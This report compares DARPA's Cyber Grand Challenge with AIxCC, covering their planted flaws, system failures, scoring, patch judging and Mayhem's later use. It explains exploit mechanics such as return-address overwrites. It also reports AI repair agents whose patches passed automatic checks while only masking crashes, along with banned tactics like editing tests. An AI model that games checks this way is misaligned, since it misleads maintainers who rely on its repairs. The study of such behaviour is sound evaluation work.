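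Wireshark, PDFBox (a PDF library) and Apache POI (a library for Microsoft Office documents) together contained 28 of the 63 flaws. Some were plainly artificial. Zhang and colleagues describe several as capture-the-flag-style backdoors that the organisers had marked with the word "flag" and that a system could fix by deleting them. In the practice rounds, according to lkmidas, a few flaws triggered only if the input contained a particular string, such as "crashycrashy". In the networking tool shadowsocks, the organisers placed five overflows with the same pattern at different lines of one large function.

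The scored repositories had 301 harnesses in all. The number per repository ranged from one, for projects such as the video decoder dav1d, to 47 for Wireshark and 55 for the traffic classifier nDPI. Every proof of vulnerability had to go through a harness, so the organisers did not score five further tasks that had none. These came from FreeRTOS, a small operating system kernel for embedded devices; lwIP, a networking library for similar devices; jt808; sms4j; and the encryption library OpenSSL, which also had a scored task with 30 harnesses.

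These exclusions show where the contest's automation stopped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could ask the systems to write their own harnesses. At the final, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* announced the release of SHERPA, a separate tool that generates harnesses automatically.

The organisers used each project for one or both of two types of task, modelled on routine events in software development. A full-codebase task corresponds to a new release, and any flaw in the repository counts. A code-change task corresponds to a proposed change that the team is about to accept, and only flaws that the change introduces or makes reachable count. Wireshark had one full-codebase task and six code-change tasks.

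For every task, the contest's server sent the system an archive of the source code and another with the OSS-Fuzz tools for building and running it. For a code-change task, it also sent a file listing the changed lines. The system then had to unpack, compile and analyse the project by itself. Sometimes the server also sent a report from a static analyser, a tool that looks for suspicious code without running it, and the system had to judge whether the report was right. The organisers issued 13 such reports, five of them deliberately wrong.

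| Final round, scored tasks | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Full-codebase tasks | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Code-change tasks | 23 | 9 | 32 |
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |

These figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and earlier accounts differ. In a post written just before DARPA announced the winners, lkmidas counted 60 tasks in 30 projects. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reported that the finalists found 54 flaws, or 77 percent of those planted, which would imply about 70. DARPA's later correction agrees with the count of 63 planted flaws.

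Some tasks contained no planted flaw and instead gave systems a chance to earn points for zero-days. These tasks are the part of the final that most resembles ordinary security work. Zhang and colleagues count eight, but their list of repositories suggests there were more. Seven repositories with one full-codebase task each had no planted flaws, and they also describe at least two code changes without any. Three of the seven repositories, dcm4che, Dicoogle and healthcare-data-harmonization, handle medical images or health records. The finalists' success rate on planted flaws therefore does not measure how they did on these three, although health care was one of the contest's stated concerns.

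The size of a code change could also indicate whether it contained a planted flaw. Changes with one ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, while changes without one ran from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. A small change narrowed the code a system had to search. A reviewer of an ordinary proposed change has the same advantage, but can't assume that it almost certainly contains a planted flaw.

### What broke in 143 unattended hours

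According to lkmidas, the three unscored practice rounds exposed many faults. In the first round, the team's main fuzzer stopped halfway because its collection of inputs had grown so large that compressing and unpacking it took too long. The component that checked crashes could not keep up with the fuzzers. Another component failed because one project's changed code used a newer version of C than the team's compiler supported, and the replacement took a major rewrite. In the second round, the message system linking the components crashed under load. Whenever the organisers changed their rules, interfaces or base software, the team spent another day or two on repairs.

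42-b3yond-6ug responded by putting stability ahead of new ideas. In the scored round it earned 70.1 points for finding flaws, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.6. But it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches. It got 14.2, against Team Atlanta's 171.0, and finished sixth.

Several teams' systems nearly stopped scoring partway through the scored round, which had seven phases. In each phase, the server released several tasks at once. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well at first, but Trail of Bits scored almost nothing after the third phase and Theori almost nothing after the fourth. Lacrosse's system was largely inactive after the early phases. Its team traced the failure to the central computer that assigned work to the system's other computers. That central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Before the failure, the system had submitted more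 than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw. Lacrosse finished with 9.6 points, while Team Atlanta, which scored in all seven phases, finished with 392.8.

Zhang and colleagues think a Wireshark task in the third phase probably triggered the problems at both Trail of Bits and Theori. Each of Wireshark's 47 harnesses compiled to a file of about 20.9 gigabytes, so building them all took nearly a terabyte of disk space. A system that did not check its free space could fill its disks and crash. Theori's system also seems to have kept working on first-phase tasks during the third phase, which would have made the problem worse. The researchers consider this the most likely explanation but do not claim to have proved it. Much of the evidence is missing because the teams chose which logs to send to the organisers, who used them mainly for live monitoring and scoring. Evidence about Mayhem's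 failure in 2016 was similarly incomplete.

A real project could also defeat a system without stopping it. Zhang and colleagues traced missed flaws to several causes of this kind:

- *Different fuzzing tools.* A libavif task used another fuzzing framework with its own way of starting the fuzzer. PDFBox shipped its own copy of Jazzer, the usual fuzzer for Java, which replaced the version the systems had installed.
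- *Flaws that depend on earlier runs.* One systemd flaw caused a crash only on the second run with the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that checked an input only once threw valid proofs away.
- *The wrong sanitizer.* A flaw in dav1d was an arithmetic overflow, which the usual memory sanitizer does not detect. Several teams had included the sanitizer that does, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.
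- *Overly coarse sorting.* Systems group similar crashes so that they do not report one flaw many times. Several treated the five shadowsocks overflows as one flaw, because they differed only by line number.

DECREE's uniformity had prevented most of these problems, so a team that could handle one program could at least run the others.

Team Atlanta's system failed on every task from Apache POI, which together contained seven planted flaws, but it kept signaling that it was running, so it looked healthy from outside. The team had also limited its repair component to 30 minutes per flaw because the system had to handle dozens of tasks at once. On one Wireshark flaw, compiling the project used up most of that time. One of the team's repair tools could fix the flaw when researchers later ran the tool alone.

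The engineering on both sides of the contest was new, and some of the failures came from the systems' own complexity. In a talk published by o2lab, the team behind Fuzzing Brain, which finished fourth, listed race conditions among its main problems. In a race condition, the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first. Such faults can also occur with artificial programs, but the large projects and varied builds put far more strain on the systems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the difference between the final scores. One cannot tell from the score alone whether a low-scoring system had weak analysis, an outage or a poor strategy.

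### What plain fuzzing could find

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran a baseline test without language models to separate the difficulty of the flaws from the reliability of the systems. For each planted flaw, they took the harness that could reach it and ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel on 16 processor cores for up to six hours, stopping early if the fuzzers found every planted flaw behind that harness. They repeated the test three times and counted a flaw as found if any run found it. The test took 8,906 processor-hours in total.

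| Planted flaws | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by baseline fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by baseline fuzzing, found by at least one finalist | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Fuzzing alone found three-quarters of the C flaws but only about a sixth of the Java ones. Java harnesses often expect input with a strict structure, such as XML, which random changes soon break. Many of the planted Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers handle both poorly. OSS-Fuzz also supplied poorer sample inputs for Java projects than for C ones. The organisers' notes show that most of the C flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd were deliberately easy.

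The seven finalists together found 54 planted flaws and missed only two of the 34 that fuzzing had found. Individual systems missed many more of those 34, but six of the seven each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzing baseline had missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gain to language models, because models were the most common addition to ordinary fuzzing. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain used little beyond basic fuzzers and language models to look for flaws, and all three found several that the baseline had missed. The researchers did not switch off individual components to measure what each one contributed, so the attribution is reasonable but untested.

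The 22 flaws that only the finalists found help explain what the models added. Fifteen were in code-change tasks, where a model could read a short list of changed lines and write an input aimed directly at them. Two teams also built fuzzers that steer towards chosen lines of code, but these fuzzers found no code-change flaw that the other teams missed. Other flaws required input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form or a message in one of the protocols curl supports. For some, the program decompressed or otherwise transformed the input before it reached the flawed code. A fuzzer that changes compressed bytes at random mostly produces data that the program rejects, while a model can write a short script that prepares the data and then compresses it.

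Both curl flaws that nobody found involved several such steps, and one of them included encryption. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models' small errors at each step added up. Several of the missed Java flaws were in PDFBox, where the organisers had placed six flaws behind a single harness. Four made the program hang and two exhausted its memory. Once a fuzzer had triggered an easily reached hang, it kept triggering the same one and rarely got further. An engineer working on real software could fix the first hang and resume fuzzing, but no finalist's system did this during the contest.

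The baseline had advantages that the finalists lacked. The researchers knew which harness led to each flaw, while a finalist's system had to divide its computing among as many as 55 harnesses in a single project. The researchers also ran each test separately, with no queue of other tasks and no central computer that might fail. The result of 34 therefore shows how hard the flaws were to trigger, not how many points a simple system would have scored. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system which reliably applied the baseline methods for finding and repairing flaws under contest conditions would have finished in the top three. That seems plausible given how many finalists stopped early, but most of the teams failed to achieve that reliability, in at least one case after a year of full-time work.

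Six of the 21 researchers work for Kudu Dynamics, which helped DARPA organise the contest, and most of the rest competed in it for Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain or Lacrosse. The fuzzer in the baseline test came from Team Atlanta's system. These ties could have biased the researchers towards the contest or the winning team, Team Atlanta, but the main findings are not flattering to either. The researchers attribute much of Team Atlanta's lead to its system staying up and running, and they report that over half the planted flaws were within reach of ordinary fuzzers. The study passed peer review at USENIX Security 2026, where Georgia Tech (2026) reports that it was a runner-up for the distinguished paper award. The contest's challenges are now public in the AIxCC archive, so other researchers can repeat the fuzzing test.

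## How each contest judged flaws and patches

In both contests, the oracle had to check whether an input exposed a flaw and whether a repaired program was safe and still worked. The second task is harder because a repaired program has to withstand any input an attacker might send, which no finite set of tests can establish.

### What counted as a proof in the CGC

In the qualifier, a system could prove a flaw by causing a crash typical of memory errors. A crash alone does not show that an attacker could do more than stop the program, and it earned nothing in the final event (CFE). There, according to DARPA's guide *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE*, a system had to take control of the program or read a secret from its memory.

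Taking control means choosing what the program does next. Suppose again that a server copies a user's name into a 64-byte block and accepts names that are too long. Near that block, the program stores a return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function finishes. A 200-byte name can overwrite that address, and the processor then jumps to wherever the new bytes point. In the qualifier, almost any name long enough to crash the server would have been enough. In the final, a system had to work out which of the 200 bytes land on the return address and put a value there that the referee required.

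The proof was a small DECREE program that communicated with the referee during the attack. It specified which bits it could control in the instruction pointer, the register that holds the address of the next instruction, and in one other register. It had to claim control of at least 20 of the 32 bits in each. The referee then sent the required values for those bits, and the proof had to make the target crash with both sets in place. Replaying a recorded crash would almost never work, because if the required values are random, it would match even the minimum 40 bits only about once in a trillion times.

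One kind of proof required the attacker to read secret data, as Heartbleed allowed. The referee filled one page of the program's memory with random bytes, and the attacker had to report any four consecutive bytes from it. The page was at a known, fixed address, according to DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, a guide for the people who wrote the programs. A blind guess would match four consecutive bytes somewhere on a 4,096-byte page about once in a million tries.

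One recorded attack combined the two ideas. Lunge Technology's *ForAllSecure targetted CSDS running CROMU_00064 in round 8* shows Mayhem attacking a program run by CSDS, the University of Idaho team. Mayhem sent bytes that overwrote a return address, so the program jumped to other bytes from Mayhem that it had just stored on its stack and ran them as instructions. Those instructions loaded one number into a register, subtracted another to get an address on the secret page, and read four bytes there.

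DECREE's executable stack and published stack address made such an attack easier to carry out, and other features made it easier to judge. The secret page was at the same address in every program, so one check worked for all of them. A program could not catch the signal from a memory fault and continue, so the referee could read the registers as the fault had left them.

### How the CGC scored a repaired program

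During the final, a system could replace its copy of a program with a repaired one. The referee installed the new version and gave a copy to every rival, along with any network filters the system had set up. DARPA justified this by Shannon's maxim, the principle that a defender should assume the enemy knows the system. Rivals could look for a mistake in the patch and write a proof aimed at that version. With seven finalists and usually 15 programs in play, each round had up to 630 combinations of attacker, defender and program, far too many for human judges.

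DARPA published the scoring formula in March 2014. For each program in each round, a system earned:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1. The referee sent the patched program ordinary requests and measured the share it still answered correctly. It also compared the program's file size, running time and memory use with the original's, and deducted points if the file had grown by more than 20 percent, or time or memory by more than 5 percent. Availability was the lower of the function and performance results, and it fell more than proportionally to the damage. DARPA published these limits in 2014. A later edition of the same document, DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), came out one day before the final, so some details may have changed.

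The security score was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the system's copy during the round, and 1 if any rival did. The evaluation score rewarded the system's own attacks and was 1 + *x*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of finalists and *x* is the number of rivals in whose copies the system had proved a flaw.

Suppose a system installs a patch that passes every test without slowing the program, no rival breaks the patch, and the system's own proofs succeed against three of its six rivals. The system earns 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 of a possible 4 points. If one rival breaks the patch, the score falls to 1.5. If the patch stops the program from working altogether, the system earns nothing, however good its attacks are.

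DECREE started a fresh copy of the program for each connection, and ordinary requests never shared a connection with attacks, so an attack on one copy could not affect the test of another. The 5 percent limits also depended on the simplified environment, because they would be hard to enforce on software whose running time varies with the disk, the network and whatever else the computer is doing.

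The qualifier had no live opponents, so DARPA also used proofs written by the challenge authors. The evaluation score was 2 if a system's own proof worked and 1 if it did not. The security score was 1 + (*R* + *C*)/2, where *R* is the share of the authors' proofs that the patch stopped, and *C* is 1 if no competitor's proof beat the patch and 0 if any did. A patch that stopped three of the authors' four proofs but not a competitor's would get 1 + 0.75/2 = 1.375 instead of the maximum of 2. If *R* was 0, the security score was also 0, so a system earned nothing for finding a flaw it did not repair.

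Even in this controlled setting, the referee's software had an error. In trials on 25 March 2016, it applied a maximum to the performance figures it reported instead of a minimum, according to DARPA's *Event FAQ*. The organisers corrected this before the final.

### What counted as a proof in AIxCC

AIxCC could not reuse the types of proof from the CGC final. Real projects have no page of secret bytes at an agreed address, and Java manages memory automatically, so an attacker usually cannot overwrite a return address in a Java program. Proofs of control would also have been working attacks on software that people use every day.

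The final's test was closer to the one in the CGC qualifier. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the program through one of the supplied harnesses. A system submitted the input and named the harness and, where relevant, the sanitizer. The referee built the project to match, ran the input and checked for the crash. Under early plans for the semifinal, which Trail of Bits described, a proof had to trigger a sanitizer that the team had specified. The final also accepted reproducible crashes that no sanitizer had caused, provided the fault was in the project and not in the harness.

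After the round, the organisers gathered the crashing inputs from all seven teams, added their own, and grouped the inputs that triggered the same underlying fault. They matched inputs by comparing the crashes and using patches they had written themselves. They treated each group as one vulnerability, rather than judging proofs against a fixed list of planted flaws, so an unexpected zero-day could score on the same terms as a planted flaw.

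### How AIxCC tested a patch

A patch was a set of changes to the project's C or Java source code. The referee applied it, rebuilt the project and ran the functional tests, which could include the project's public tests and others the organisers had written. After the deadline, the referee ran the patched program on every input in the relevant group, whichever team had found it. If any input still caused a crash, the patch failed.

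This was a change from the semifinal, where the organisers tested a patch only against the proof that the same team had submitted with it. According to Zhang and colleagues, that rule disadvantaged systems that repaired flaws well but struggled to find them. It also made it easier for weak patches to pass. For example, if a team's proof is a 200-byte name, a patch that rejects names of exactly 200 bytes will stop it but still let through a rival's 150-byte name. Trail of Bits, by then a finalist, welcomed the new rule in *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) as an incentive to repair the cause of a flaw.

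DARPA also banned patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the flaw. It gave the example of a double free, in which a program releases the same block of memory twice. Deleting every release prevents the crash, but the program then never gives any memory back and may eventually run out. DARPA called this a "Superman" defence. It also banned patches that edited the harness or the tests, and patches that moved the faulty code into a separate process to hide it from the sanitizer. Reviewers examined the patches after the round.

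The rules also banned systems from finding planted flaws by comparing a challenge with the project's public code, which could have revealed the organisers' changes without the system understanding them. DARPA warned that doing this would probably lead to disqualification. The referee could not tell from a crashing input whether a system had made the comparison, so enforcing the ban depended on audits of the systems.

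### The AIxCC score, with an example

A team's score was the sum of its task scores. For each task, DARPA added the points for proofs, patches, verdicts on static-analysis reports, and bundles, then multiplied the total by an accuracy multiplier, AM. A bundle is a claim that certain submissions concern the same flaw, such as a proof of the flaw and the patch that repairs it.

| Submission | Points | Raises accuracy | Lowers accuracy | No effect |
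|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | One reproducible proof per flaw | A crash that the referee cannot reproduce | Further proofs of the same flaw |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A patch that the referee selects for scoring | A patch that does not apply, build or stop a known flaw, or that duplicates another | A patch that builds but fails a functional test |
| Verdict on a static-analysis report | 0.5 to 1 | A correct final verdict | A wrong verdict, or one that the system later replaces | None |
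| Bundle | Up to 7, or down to −7 | A correct set of links | A wrong or duplicate set | None |

Except for bundles, each type of submission had a maximum value of 2, 6 or 1 points, which the referee multiplied by a time factor:

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

This factor fell from 1 at the start of the task to 0.5 at the deadline. Systems had 12 hours for a full-codebase task and 6 for a code-change task. For verdicts, time was counted from when the report arrived.

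The accuracy multiplier was:

AM = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones.

If a system submits a proof at hour 3 of a 12-hour task, nine hours remain, so τ = 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875 and the proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. If the system then submits a patch at hour 6, when τ = 0.75, the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Correctly bundling the two adds half their combined value, or 3.125 points, for a total of 9.375.

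Suppose the system also submitted an earlier patch that did not build. It now has three accurate submissions and one inaccurate one, so *r* = 0.75 and AM = 1 − 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.996. The final score is about 9.34, only 0.04 points lower than without the failed patch. If the earlier patch had built but failed a functional test, it would not have lowered the score, because DARPA reasoned that engineers often revise a patch after an automatic test fails.

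A rival's input could lower the score much more. If one had defeated the system's good patch, the system would have lost the 4.5 points and at least the 2.25 points that the patch added to the bundle.

DARPA intended the multiplier to discourage systems from submitting guesses. The penalty was small for the first few failures and grew much larger as they accumulated. In the example, a successful patch for another flaw would earn 3 points even at the deadline, so the first guess would raise the expected score if it had slightly more than a 1 percent chance of success. With three accurate submissions, three failures would reduce the multiplier to 0.94, and nine would reduce it to 0.68.

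The accuracy multiplier reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points and Trail of Bits' by 0.6. Without these deductions, Theori would have had about 227 points and Trail of Bits 220, so Theori would have taken second place and doubled its prize money. Theori had taken more risks, and some of them succeeded. Team Atlanta reported that Theori produced three correct patches by analysing the code alone, without any crashing input.

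### Accepting patches that were wrong

The best measurement of the automatic checks' error rate comes from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues ran after the contest. They gave two repair agents each planted flaw, along with a crashing input and the sanitizer's report. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple repair agent that was also part of Team Atlanta's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and each made three runs on each flaw. The researchers checked automatically whether each patched program built, survived the crashing input and passed the functional tests. Two people then independently reviewed the patches that passed.

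| Planted flaws, out of 63 | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| A patch passed every automatic check | 53 | 57 |
| Reviewers rejected the result | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Reviewers accepted a patch | 33 | 31 |

The agents repaired 84 and 90 percent of the flaws according to the automatic checks alone. The review lowered these figures to 52 and 49 percent, which reversed the order of the two agents. The gap between them is too small to show which is better, but the reversal shows that automatic checks can get a close ranking wrong.

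Some of the rejected patches hid the failure without repairing its cause. When a program entered an endless loop, for instance, an agent might limit the number of repetitions. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. In mongoose, a networking library, the sanitizer reports listed source files that the build did not use, because the project combines its code into one large file. The agents patched those files, so the flaw remained.

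Other patches stopped the crash but changed what the program did. A patch to the image library libavif produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels. One systemd patch caused a memory leak by removing a call that released memory. Some Wireshark patches used the length stated in the packet instead of the length the program had already verified. No functional test covered these cases, and running more crashing inputs would not have caught the wrong colours because the program no longer crashed.

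AIxCC's actual judging may have been more accurate than the experiment's, because it also used inputs from seven teams, which could have exposed some of the incomplete repairs. The finalists' systems also checked their own patches before submitting them. Zhang and colleagues report that 83.8 percent of Team Atlanta's patches were accurate, as were 79.2 percent of Trail of Bits' and 100 percent of Shellphish's, but only 31.7 percent of Theori's and 23.3 percent of Fuzzing Brain's. Most of the invalid patches from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two tasks, and the researchers think the systems were probably generating many patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Newer models may also write better patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt any repair rate based only on a crashing input and a project's existing tests.

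Bundles were much more reliable. Of the finalists' 99 bundles, 91 were correct. Of the eight errors, seven came from a patch that did not work and one from linking submissions that did not belong together.

The CGC accepted flawed programs for a different reason. In the final, a program received full marks for security in every round in which no rival broke it, even if its owner had left the planted flaw in place. For the 62 programs in which no competitor proved a flaw, patching could not improve the security score and could only reduce availability. This helps explain why Mayhem kept its lead after it stopped submitting anything. The qualifier used the authors' proofs, which would have exposed these unrepaired flaws.

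The CGC referee also counted a patch as successful if it added a general defence that made the flaw useless to attackers without removing it. This standard was reasonable for a contest about defending running programs, but it would suit AIxCC less well because maintainers have to read a repair and work with it for years.

### Rejecting real flaws and good repairs

A crash test can confirm only flaws that cause a detectable failure. If a medical records server shows one patient's file to another patient, the program may run normally and trigger no sanitizer, so the flaw would score no points in AIxCC. Flaws that no harness could reach also scored no points.

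Even a flaw that does cause a failure may show up only with a particular sanitizer, as in dav1d, or after repeated runs, as in systemd. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, which also helps catch crashes that occur by chance. If an input crashes a program in 1 percent of independent runs, 100 runs have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one crash.

A system could also submit a patch for a flaw it had not proved, but the patch earned points only if it stopped a crash that another team or the organisers had produced. A correct repair of a real flaw that nobody had triggered would therefore earn nothing and lower the system's accuracy. Three finalists submitted such patches but delayed them to try to limit this risk. Theori waited at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline.

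If the referee mistakenly grouped inputs for two different flaws, a correct repair of either flaw would fail on the inputs for the other. The scoring also favored separate patches, because a patch earned at most 6 points however many flaws it fixed. A system could earn up to 30 points for repairing the five similar overflows in shadowsocks separately, but only 6 for one change that fixed them all. Many maintainers would probably prefer the single change.

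Crash tests have the same weakness when used to judge the static-analysis reports. A crash can confirm that a reported flaw is real, but the lack of a crash does not show that the report is wrong. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits gave a verdict only when one of their proofs matched a report, so they could not identify any of the five false reports, and Team Atlanta mistakenly matched proofs to two of them. 42-b3yond-6ug had a language model judge the reports and got the best result, with 10 of the 13 right. The referee could mark these verdicts only because the organisers had decided in advance which reports would be false.

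The CGC final had the opposite bias. A flaw that only let an attacker crash a program did not count, although taking a service offline can cause serious harm. Leaking data from outside the secret page did not count either. But a successful CGC proof showed what an attacker could achieve. An AIxCC crash does not show this, and a project's maintainers may not regard the input that caused it as a threat.

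### What the judging cost

In the CGC, people did most of the work of judging before the match, when they built DECREE and the referee and wrote the tests, proofs and repairs. After that, judging another attack took little extra work. Each of the final's 96 rounds allowed 630 combinations of attacker, defender and program, or about 60,000 over the whole final.

AIxCC could use harnesses and tests that projects already had, but it still needed people to judge patches afterwards. In the experiment with the two repair agents, model fees came to about $341, while the reviews took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes for each of the 110 results that passed the automatic checks. Better tests would reduce the work, but someone has to write them, and a reviewer may discover that a test is missing only by reading a bad patch. This makes it hard to judge repairs of real code correctly without spending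 a lot of time on review.

### Testing a patch against an adversary

The CGC could check whether a patch withstood attacks from a rival that had studied it, which AIxCC did not do. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that one team's crashing inputs could defeat other teams' patches and lower those teams' accuracy. However, AIxCC systems did not receive their rivals' patches, so they could only aim their inputs at the unrepaired program.

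The difference matters when a patch contains a new mistake. Suppose an agent repairs the server by rejecting any name longer than 64 bytes, but treats the length as a number that can be negative. A length of −1 passes the check, and the copying routine then reads it as an enormous positive number. If the original program never accepted negative lengths, none of the inputs that crashed it would include one, so the patch could pass every AIxCC test. A CGC rival with a copy of the patched program could look for this kind of error.

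Two AIxCC finalists, Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish, built a partial substitute into their own systems by briefly fuzzing each patched program before submitting the patch, for five minutes in Shellphish's case. Shellphish's perfect accuracy is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a combination of strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched. Fuzzing Brain had the lowest accuracy they report, so fuzzing a patch was not enough by itself.

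The CGC also measured how much a patch slowed a program down. For AIxCC, DARPA considered recognising patches with little effect on performance, but gave no points for low overhead. A patch that made a program much slower could therefore still get a full score if it passed the functional tests and the review.

AIxCC's use of real code only partly explains why it lacked adversarial testing. Its organisers could have sent each patch to the other teams, as the CGC's organisers had done. They instead designed the scoring around maintainers, who need usable repairs more than a contest between attackers and defenders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future competition could have systems attack one another's patches.

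## What carried over from the Cyber Grand Challenge

After the final, several teams kept working on their systems, and some sold or published them. Code, methods, people and products can carry over separately. A company may sell a product after rewriting most of its code, and a method can spread even if nobody reuses the system that introduced it. How much credit the contest deserves also depends on what the teams could do before it, and the winning team could already find flaws in ordinary software.

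### Mayhem on Debian, before the contest

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started building Mayhem in 2010 and founded ForAllSecure in 2012, according to Brumley's article in IEEE Spectrum. By mid-2013, a year before DARPA released DECREE, they had run Mayhem on about 23,000 Debian programs and found about 1,200 crashes to report. According to *Mayhem finds 1200 bugs* (Edge, 2013), the team ran Mayhem for only five minutes on each program and reported at most one bug per program and five per package. Each report included the input that caused the crash and a script to reproduce it.

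Most of the crashes were not security problems. Russ Allbery, quoted by Seifried (2013) in *Re*, a message to the oss-security mailing list, looked at some of the reports and saw only command-line programs crashing on certain inputs. Rebert (2013), who later captained ForAllSecure's CGC team, agreed in his own message to the list, also titled *Re*, that most had no security implications, but he thought it highly likely that a few did.

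This is because Mayhem treated environment variables, command-line arguments, files and typed input as possible sources of hostile data, but not network connections. People who run a program on their own computer already control the first four, so a crash helps an attacker mainly when the program has more privileges than the person running it, or when the attacker can persuade someone else to open a crafted file.

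The team then looked for a way to reduce the number of paths that symbolic execution has to follow one by one. Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*, described MergePoint, a system that summarises many paths through a stretch of code in one formula. When it meets something hard to summarise, such as a system call, it returns to following single paths. The researchers reported that the technique found twice as many bugs as earlier symbolic execution, and they counted 11,687 distinct bugs across 33,248 Debian programs.

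Brumley later gave figures for 37,391 programs, which he described as every program in Debian. After three years of processor time, the team had found 2.6 million crashes, which it traced to 13,875 new bugs, and had produced 250 exploits that would open a shell, a prompt from which an attacker can run commands. In IEEE Spectrum, Brumley instead described the result as nearly 14,000 vulnerabilities, 250 of them new. The MergePoint results fit the first description better, because they included 224 crashes in which the input had overwritten a saved return address, a number close to the 250 exploits and far below the 13,875 new bugs.

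Brumley put the cost at 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit. In the research notes *Enhancing symbolic execution with veritesting*, Reid calls the cost per bug an imperfect measure, partly because sorting crashes into bugs is approximate. With nearly 190 crashes for every bug, a slightly different sorting rule could change the bug count considerably. The count of 250 exploits also somewhat overstates their value. Edge pointed out that people usually start these programs from a shell, so an exploit that only opens a shell gives them nothing new.

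The best evidence for the Debian work comes from Debian's maintainers. The team reported 1,043 crashes to them, and by the time it published an updated account, the maintainers had fixed 229 and marked none of the reports as unreproducible. The fixes show that many of the bugs were real, but not that they were dangerous.

Mayhem could already analyse ordinary Linux programs, including those that read files and command-line arguments, before it competed on DECREE, which had neither. The contest therefore can't have caused that ability. DARPA may still deserve some credit, since Edge noted that the agency had helped to fund the original Mayhem research.

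### The match against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the DEF CON capture-the-flag tournament and finished last of 15 teams. PPP, the Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley mentors, won with 113,555 points. Mayhem scored 72,047, 1,321 fewer than the team above it. Brumley reports that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

Mayhem may have been further behind the winners than the margin suggests, because the tournament used the CGC's format and Mayhem had kept its lead under similar rules in the CGC final while idle. But Brumley describes one case in which Mayhem did better than PPP's players. They suspected a flaw in a particular line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem solved the conditions on the program's state in a fraction of a second.

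Like the Cyber Grand Challenge, the DEF CON tournament used simplified software. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which ran the tournament, announced beforehand that every challenge would be a DECREE program for x86 processors, instead of the usual wide mix of formats, and gave all the teams the interfaces that the CGC machines used. Mayhem therefore met new opponents on the platform its makers had spent two years preparing for, while the human players had to adapt to it. Mayhem's last place does not show that it was weak on web browsers or operating systems, and a better result would have been little evidence that it was strong on them.

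Mechanical Phish also took part, assisting its makers, the Shellphish team. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) report in *Mechanical Phish* that the system watched how the human players interacted with each program and used their inputs as starting points for its own search. The machine found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities by building on human input. These vulnerabilities often lay deep in a program, where the machine would not have reached on its own. The combination was useful but not decisive, as the team finished tenth. Its targets were also DECREE programs.

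### Mayhem as a product

In 2017 the Pentagon's office for working with start-ups, then called DIUx, gave ForAllSecure a two-year contract. CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used* reported that the contract was worth seven figures and was meant to find flaws in military systems, including those of Navy ships and aircraft. It was part of a larger programme, Voltron, which offered tools for finding flaws to several defence agencies. Brumley told CyberScoop that ForAllSecure was already supplying technology firms in the United States.

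A later company announcement, ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense*, describes a contract open to any defence or intelligence organisation, with a ceiling of $45 million. That is the most the government may spend, so it does not show how much anyone bought. The contracts are better evidence than the company's praise, because officials had to decide that Mayhem was worth paying for, and a second deal suggests that some early users were satisfied. They do not show how many flaws Mayhem found in military software, how serious those flaws were, or whether a free fuzzer would have found them too. Such evidence may exist without being public, since ForAllSecure notes that results like Mayhem's can be classified.

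The company did not have to add Linux support to Mayhem, but it did have to make the contest system something other people could install and use. Brumley called version 0.4 "terrible in more than one dimension", and version 1.4 followed dozens of rounds of user feedback. Defence customers wanted to run Mayhem on closed networks, and commercial customers wanted to run it in rented clouds. Supporting both took perhaps 20 percent longer.

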